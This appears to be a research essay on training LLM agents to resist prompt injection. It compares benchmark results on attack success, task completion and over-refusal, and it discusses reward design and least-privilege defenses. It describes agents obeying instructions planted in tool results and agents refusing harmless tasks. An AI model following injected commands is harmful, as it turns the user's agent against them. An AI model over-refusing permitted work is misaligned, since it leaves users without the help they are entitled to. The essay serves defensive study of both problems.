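A score near zero on an old test doesn't mean the agent would resist attacks elsewhere. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds. Most such benchmarks also contain few helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in first. An agent can therefore do well by sticking to its original plan and ignoring every instruction it reads along the way.

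All 60 tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark by Li and colleagues, require replanning and include at least one helpful instruction. They take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Against Meta SecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to ignore commands in outside data, 1.9% of attacks succeeded on AgentDojo and 9.0% on AgentDyn. But AgentDyn may not stay useful for long. Li and colleagues acknowledge that its attacks are fairly weak against the latest models, which have probably been trained on the same style of attack.

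### Safer, or just less active?

An attack can also fail because the agent gets nothing done. CaMeL, a defense that converts the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any outside data, stopped every attack on AgentDyn. But it completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison.

Training can have the same effect, though milder. The table shows the percentage of harmless tasks that the agents in *AgentDoG 1.5* completed and their attack success rates, also in percent. The last column is the score on BFCL, the test of tool use.

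| Training | Attack success, AgentDyn | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDyn | Attack success, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks completed, AgentDojo | BFCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 12.08 | 49.44 | 10.48 | 77.19 | 76.04 |
| Harmless data only | 9.75 | 25.00 | 4.84 | 36.06 | 83.21 |
| With unfiltered safety data | 2.46 | 6.11 | 0.53 | 38.50 | 78.69 |
| With filtered safety data | 0.97 | 6.11 | 0.67 | 42.53 | 81.12 |

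On AgentDyn, the attack success rate fell from 12.08% to 0.97%, but the number of tasks the agent completed also fell, from about 30 of 60 to about 4. If the attack success rate had fallen only in proportion to tasks completed, it would have been 1.5%. That is within three attacks of the measured result, so the agent's lost ability could explain nearly all of the apparent safety gain. The same calculation for AgentDojo gives 5.8%, far above the measured 0.67%, so the agent did learn to resist those attacks.

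Incompetence probably explains less of the drop in attack success on AgentDyn than the calculation suggests. Training on harmless data alone halved task completion there but lowered attack success by only a fifth. The injected tasks are deliberately simple, so an agent that can no longer complete a seven-step task may still carry out a one-line command.

The safety data caused only part of the lost ability. Harmless data had already cut completion on AgentDyn to 25.00%, perhaps because the 50,000 public trajectories taught simpler routines than the model already knew. Adding the safety data cut it further, to 6.11%, but slightly raised completion on AgentDojo. This may be because the safety trajectories teach the agent to reject instructions inserted into tool results, while AgentDyn's tasks require it to follow some of them.

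BFCL scores rose in every trained version, but BFCL mostly tests whether a model picks the right function and fills in its arguments correctly. A developer who used it as the only measure of utility would have reported a safer and more capable agent.

The most extreme case is in the RUBAS experiments. Direct preference optimization (DPO) gave GLM-4.7-Flash the lowest average risk of any training method, 6.9%, but also a BFCL score of 0%. The model had broken down, and Loye and colleagues rightly exclude it from their ranking.

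### What additional safety examples cost

Adding safety examples can keep making a model less useful after the safety gains have slowed. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the language model Llama-2-7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 50 to 1,000 safety examples. When the safety examples were chosen at random, the attack success rate was 50.7% with 50 of them, 14.4% with 250, 8.7% with 500 and 7.1% with 1,000. Doubling from 250 to 500 lowered the rate by 5.7 percentage points, and doubling again to 1,000 lowered it by 1.6.

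The study also tested a selection method called behavior-aware sampling, which keeps only refusals of harmful requests and spreads them evenly across types of harm. Compared with random selection, it lowered the attack success rate by 7 points with 150 examples, but by less than 1 point with 1,000.

In an appendix ablation, Pham and colleagues measured refusals of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" These refusals rose noticeably as the number of safety examples grew, even though such examples never exceeded 5% of the training data. The paper gives the refusal rates only in a plot, so it's hard to compare the increase precisely with the 1.6-point gain.

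Extra safety training can do more harm than good if it makes an agent refuse more harmless tasks. Suppose one task in 1,000 contains an attack, and the training lowers the attack success rate by 1.6 points but raises over-refusal by one point. Per million tasks, the agent then prevents 16 successful attacks and refuses about 10,000 more harmless tasks. The extra examples are worthwhile only if a successful attack does more than 600 times as much damage as a refused task. That may be true for an agent that runs bank transfers but not for one that sorts photos. Developers need a utility curve alongside the safety curve to judge whether the training is worthwhile.

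Adding more safety examples doesn't have to increase over-refusal. Over-refusal fell in *WildTeaming at Scale*, where about half the added examples were harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The effect on over-refusal seems to depend on what the model learns from the added examples.

Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) provide evidence of this for agents in *Beyond Task Completion*. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Their full dataset has 2,199 trajectories of ordinary tasks, another 460 in which the agent avoids a hazard (such as a fake website) and still finishes the task, and only 81 refusals. They compared mixtures of this data at the same number of training steps. OSWorld measures ordinary desktop work, and OS-BLIND measures how often the agent avoids causing harm. Both scores are percentages.

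| Training data | Tasks completed, OSWorld | Attacks avoided, OS-BLIND |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary tasks | 49.03 | 6.70 |
| Ordinary tasks and hazard avoidance | 53.19 | 13.00 |
| Ordinary tasks and refusals | 48.48 | 67.70 |
| Ordinary tasks and more refusals | 43.21 | 66.70 |
| All three kinds | 49.72 | 66.30 |

The refusals produced most of the safety gain, but adding more of them did not improve safety further and lowered the agent's task completion by 5 points. A safety curve would not show that drop, so the plateau would look harmless.

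Kang and colleagues warn that the OS-BLIND score counts finishing a task safely, refusing it and failing by accident as equally good. So the last three agents in the table could differ a lot in how often they finish tasks safely, even though their scores are nearly the same.

### Do safety and usefulness have to conflict?

The agent trained on all three kinds of data did better than the untrained model on both tests. The untrained model completed 41.80% of OSWorld tasks and avoided 5% of attacks. After further reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, the trained agent completed 54.17% and avoided 64.30%. Training on ToolHazard's scenarios also made agents harder to hijack and better at AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

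Plaut (2026) got the opposite result in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. Plaut trained four models with DPO on half of ToolEmu's tasks and tested them on the rest, scoring safety and helpfulness separately. Across all training setups, gains on one score came with losses on the other, and a straight line explained 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both goals at once gave results along the same line.

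The training data included behavior that was both safe and helpful. An agent that looks up the missing information and then acts typically gets full marks on both scores, while one that stops to offer the user clear options loses only one of the three points for helpfulness. The trained models didn't reliably learn these strategies. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, too little data or a real conflict between safety and helpfulness, and notes that the dataset for training on both goals was much smaller than the others. The results from Kang and colleagues make an unavoidable conflict less likely, although their tasks were different.

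### Can an agent learn what it is allowed to do?

A more radical explanation for a plateau is that the agent lacks the information it needs to act safely. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) argue that this is usually the case and that no amount of refusal training can fix it.

1. Harmful text is harmful because of what it contains. A model can learn to recognize it from labeled examples, and withholding the text prevents the harm.
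2. Whether an action is harmful depends on the authority behind it. If auth(*a*) is the authority that action *a* uses and A is the authority the user granted, the action oversteps when auth(*a*) is not contained in A. The same command to delete an account can be routine or disastrous.
3. It also depends on where the instruction came from, because an attacker may have planted it.
4. Neither the granted authority nor the true origin of an instruction is in the text that the model sees.
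5. Training can therefore teach only surface features that often accompany danger, such as suspicious words.
6. Safety has to come from a separate program that knows what the user authorized and blocks or narrows any action that exceeds it. Security engineers call this the principle of least privilege.

They offer three lines of evidence, all from studies they coauthored. In single-turn tests, one word associated with attacks could raise a defended model's false refusals by up to 50%. In multi-step tasks, defended agents often failed at the first step, before reading anything an attacker could have written. Models with no such training regularly chose more powerful tools than the task required, and they stayed within the necessary authority throughout in fewer than 15% of requests.

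If premise 4 is right, it creates a floor that has nothing to do with coverage, redundancy or labels. Let *x* be everything the agent can see, and *p*(*x*) the probability that an action is authorized given *x*. If the agent must either act or refuse, its average error can't be lower than

E[min(*p*(*x*), 1 − *p*(*x*))]

Suppose 100 identical requests to delete an account arrive, and 90 come from people who are entitled to make them. The best policy is to comply every time, which is wrong 10 times, and more training examples wouldn't change that. This remaining error is part of E∞ in the power law. The agent can reduce it only if *x* changes, for example because the software supplies a list of permissions or the agent asks someone.

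But premise 4 is too strong as a general claim. In the disk example, the user's request and the note in "old_export" are enough to show that deleting the folder would be wrong. Agent software can also usually distinguish the user's text from a tool's and mark each accordingly.

Meta SecAlign relies on this kind of marking, with a separate role for untrusted input. Li and Zhao (2026) object that someone has to identify the untrusted text in advance, and that in deployment the method did worse than no defense. Their own measurements of harmless work are more favorable to it. In *The Autonomy Tax*, they ran defended agents on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks, sometimes adding attack-like phrases to the tool results.

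| Model | Valid first action | Tasks finished |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B, no defense | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B, no defense | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B, StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

StruQ and SecAlign are older methods that train a model to ignore injected instructions. They severely reduced models' scores, especially Mistral's, but Meta SecAlign lowered scores by only about a point. The 70-billion-parameter version completed 55% of AgentDyn's tasks without attacks, compared with 10% for the model it was built from, and was slightly harder to hijack. The diagnosis may be partly right, since a defense that gave the model more information about where text came from kept it useful. But the model learned to use that information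 through training, which contradicts the conclusion that training can't teach a model to do so.

The first-step failures are also weaker evidence than they appear. Most of StruQ's first-step failures were malformed commands, which suggests damage to the agent's ability to use tools rather than confusion about authority. In *The Autonomy Tax*, the percentages of finished and timed-out tasks always add up to 100%, so "finished" seems to mean that the agent stopped before the step limit, whether or not it did the task correctly.

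The low scores on overpowered tools show that current models don't limit themselves to the tools they need, but not that models can't learn to. Grading an agent's choice requires a reference answer for which tool would have been enough. If that answer follows from the request and the tool descriptions, a model could learn to find it.

### More context without more training

Agents can become much safer without any change to their parameters. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave seven models 400 harmful requests, either at the start of a session or after up to 20 ordinary tasks with no safety content. Llama-3.1-8B behaved safely 5.7% of the time at the start and 57.8% after 20 tasks. The smallest gain was 8.9 percentage points, for a model that started at 82.9%.

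Since the earlier tasks contained no information about what was authorized, the models must already have been able to recognize many of these requests as harmful. This counts against the idea that missing information explains most failures. However, the requests involved dangers visible in the text, such as fraud and privacy violations, so the experiment doesn't test the hidden cases Li and Zhao have in mind. It does show that a plateau on a benchmark that opens with the threat, as most do, may not reflect how the agent behaves later in a session.

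In *AgentBoundary* (2026), a separate model corrects the reasoning of an unchanged agent after the agent has read the instructions and tool results but before it acts. The correction increased the amount of authorized work completed in all ten combinations of model and agent software tested, and it maintained or improved safety against covertly malicious tasks in eight. An agent that has stopped improving with training may therefore still improve when something prompts it to reconsider.

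### Changing the training method

*AgentDoG 1.5* compares supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and the first followed by the second, all starting from Qwen3.5-4B. Figures are percentages.

| Measure | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentHarm, refusals (higher is better) | 28.41 | 75.00 | 59.09 | 77.27 |
| Agent-SafetyBench, safe responses (higher is better) | 34.37 | 53.23 | 45.81 | 59.32 |
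| Agent Security Bench, attack success (lower is better) | 90.39 | 23.82 | 64.99 | 46.80 |
| AgentDojo, attack success (lower is better) | 10.48 | 0.67 | 4.61 | 2.79 |
| AgentDojo, harmless tasks completed (higher is better) | 77.19 | 42.53 | 80.51 | 52.96 |
| AgentDyn, attack success (lower is better) | 12.08 | 0.97 | 7.25 | 3.14 |
| AgentDyn, harmless tasks completed (higher is better) | 49.44 | 6.11 | 19.44 | 22.78 |

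Adding reinforcement learning after supervised training raised the share of safe responses on Agent-SafetyBench by 6 percentage points and nearly quadrupled task completion on AgentDyn, but it doubled the attack success rate on Agent Security Bench. On the prompt injection tests, reinforcement learning mostly restored some usefulness while reducing safety to some extent.

The reward formula may explain why. For tasks with an injected attack, it is

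R = 0.25·U·S + 0.25·S + 0.5·U

where U measures completion of the user's task and S measures safety. If both run from 0 to 1, an agent that finishes the task but also obeys the attacker earns 0.5, while one that safely does nothing earns 0.25. The formula discourages blanket refusal, but it rewards a hijacked worker more than a safe idler. A different weighting might have produced a safer agent from the same tasks.

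The two stages in this comparison differ in their data as well as their training method. The supervised stage used the filtered safety trajectories and the harmless ones, while the reinforcement stage used 15,222 other tasks. The laboratory also reported the best of several saved versions from each reinforcement run, which makes that method's results look slightly better.

Loye and colleagues came closer to changing only the method. All of their training used the same 2,000 harmful, 235 ambiguous and 118 harmless tasks. Their method, RUBAS, scores each attempt against a checklist written for that task, covering the choice of tools, the inputs, the final answer and helpfulness. A simpler rule checks only whether the agent refused, whether it used any tools and whether those tools were safe. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. Average risk combines four safety tests, including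 InjecAgent, a test of prompt injection.

| Training | Average risk | Attack success, InjecAgent | BFCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.7 | 5.5 | 83.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.1 | 21.9 | 57.6 |
| DPO | 37.6 | 4.0 | 60.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, simple rule | 24.2 | 2.3 | 80.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, checklist | 15.9 | 0.1 | 79.5 |

Reinforcement learning produced much better results than supervised fine-tuning on the same 2,353 tasks, with far less damage to tool use. A developer who had tried only supervised fine-tuning might have blamed the tasks for the disappointing result. Supervised fine-tuning also quadrupled the success of prompt injections, which supports another of Li and Zhao's claims, that safety training can make a model less safe.

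Still, the methods didn't learn from equal amounts of experience. The supervised model imitated filtered trajectories from Gemini 2.5 Flash, while reinforcement learning gave the model eight attempts at each task in each of three passes, or about 56,000 attempts in all. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), which isn't about safety, found that supervised training generalized better than reinforcement learning when it had a carefully mixed dataset and the same budget of sampled attempts. Some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage in safety training may come from the extra data it generates.

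Comparing the simple rule with the checklist is cleaner, because only the reward differs. The checklist lowered the average risk by 8 points for Qwen3-8B but by less than 2 for Qwen3-14B. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the simple rule broke the model, while the checklist lowered its risk from 37.1% to 28.2%. So the reward can limit an agent's safety, but how much a better one helps varies a lot between models.

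### Same data, harder test or different method

A developer can check whether the test is limiting the curve by running existing agents on a harder test, without any new training. For example, agents trained on 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 scenarios might all fall for about 0.5% of AgentDojo's attacks. If the test is the limit, the agents trained on more scenarios should be safer on the harder test while completing at least as many harmless tasks. The Agent-R² models showed a similar split in capability, where scores flattened on one test but kept rising on another.

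If the training method is the limit, retraining on the same scenarios with a different method or reward should make the agent safer without making it less useful. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of sampled attempts. It would also include at least two training set sizes, because a better method might make the agent safer at every size even if adding scenarios still helps little.

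Neither change would help much if the agent lacks the information it needs. In that case, results should improve if the developer keeps the same scenarios but adds a record of what the user has authorized, or lets the agent ask.
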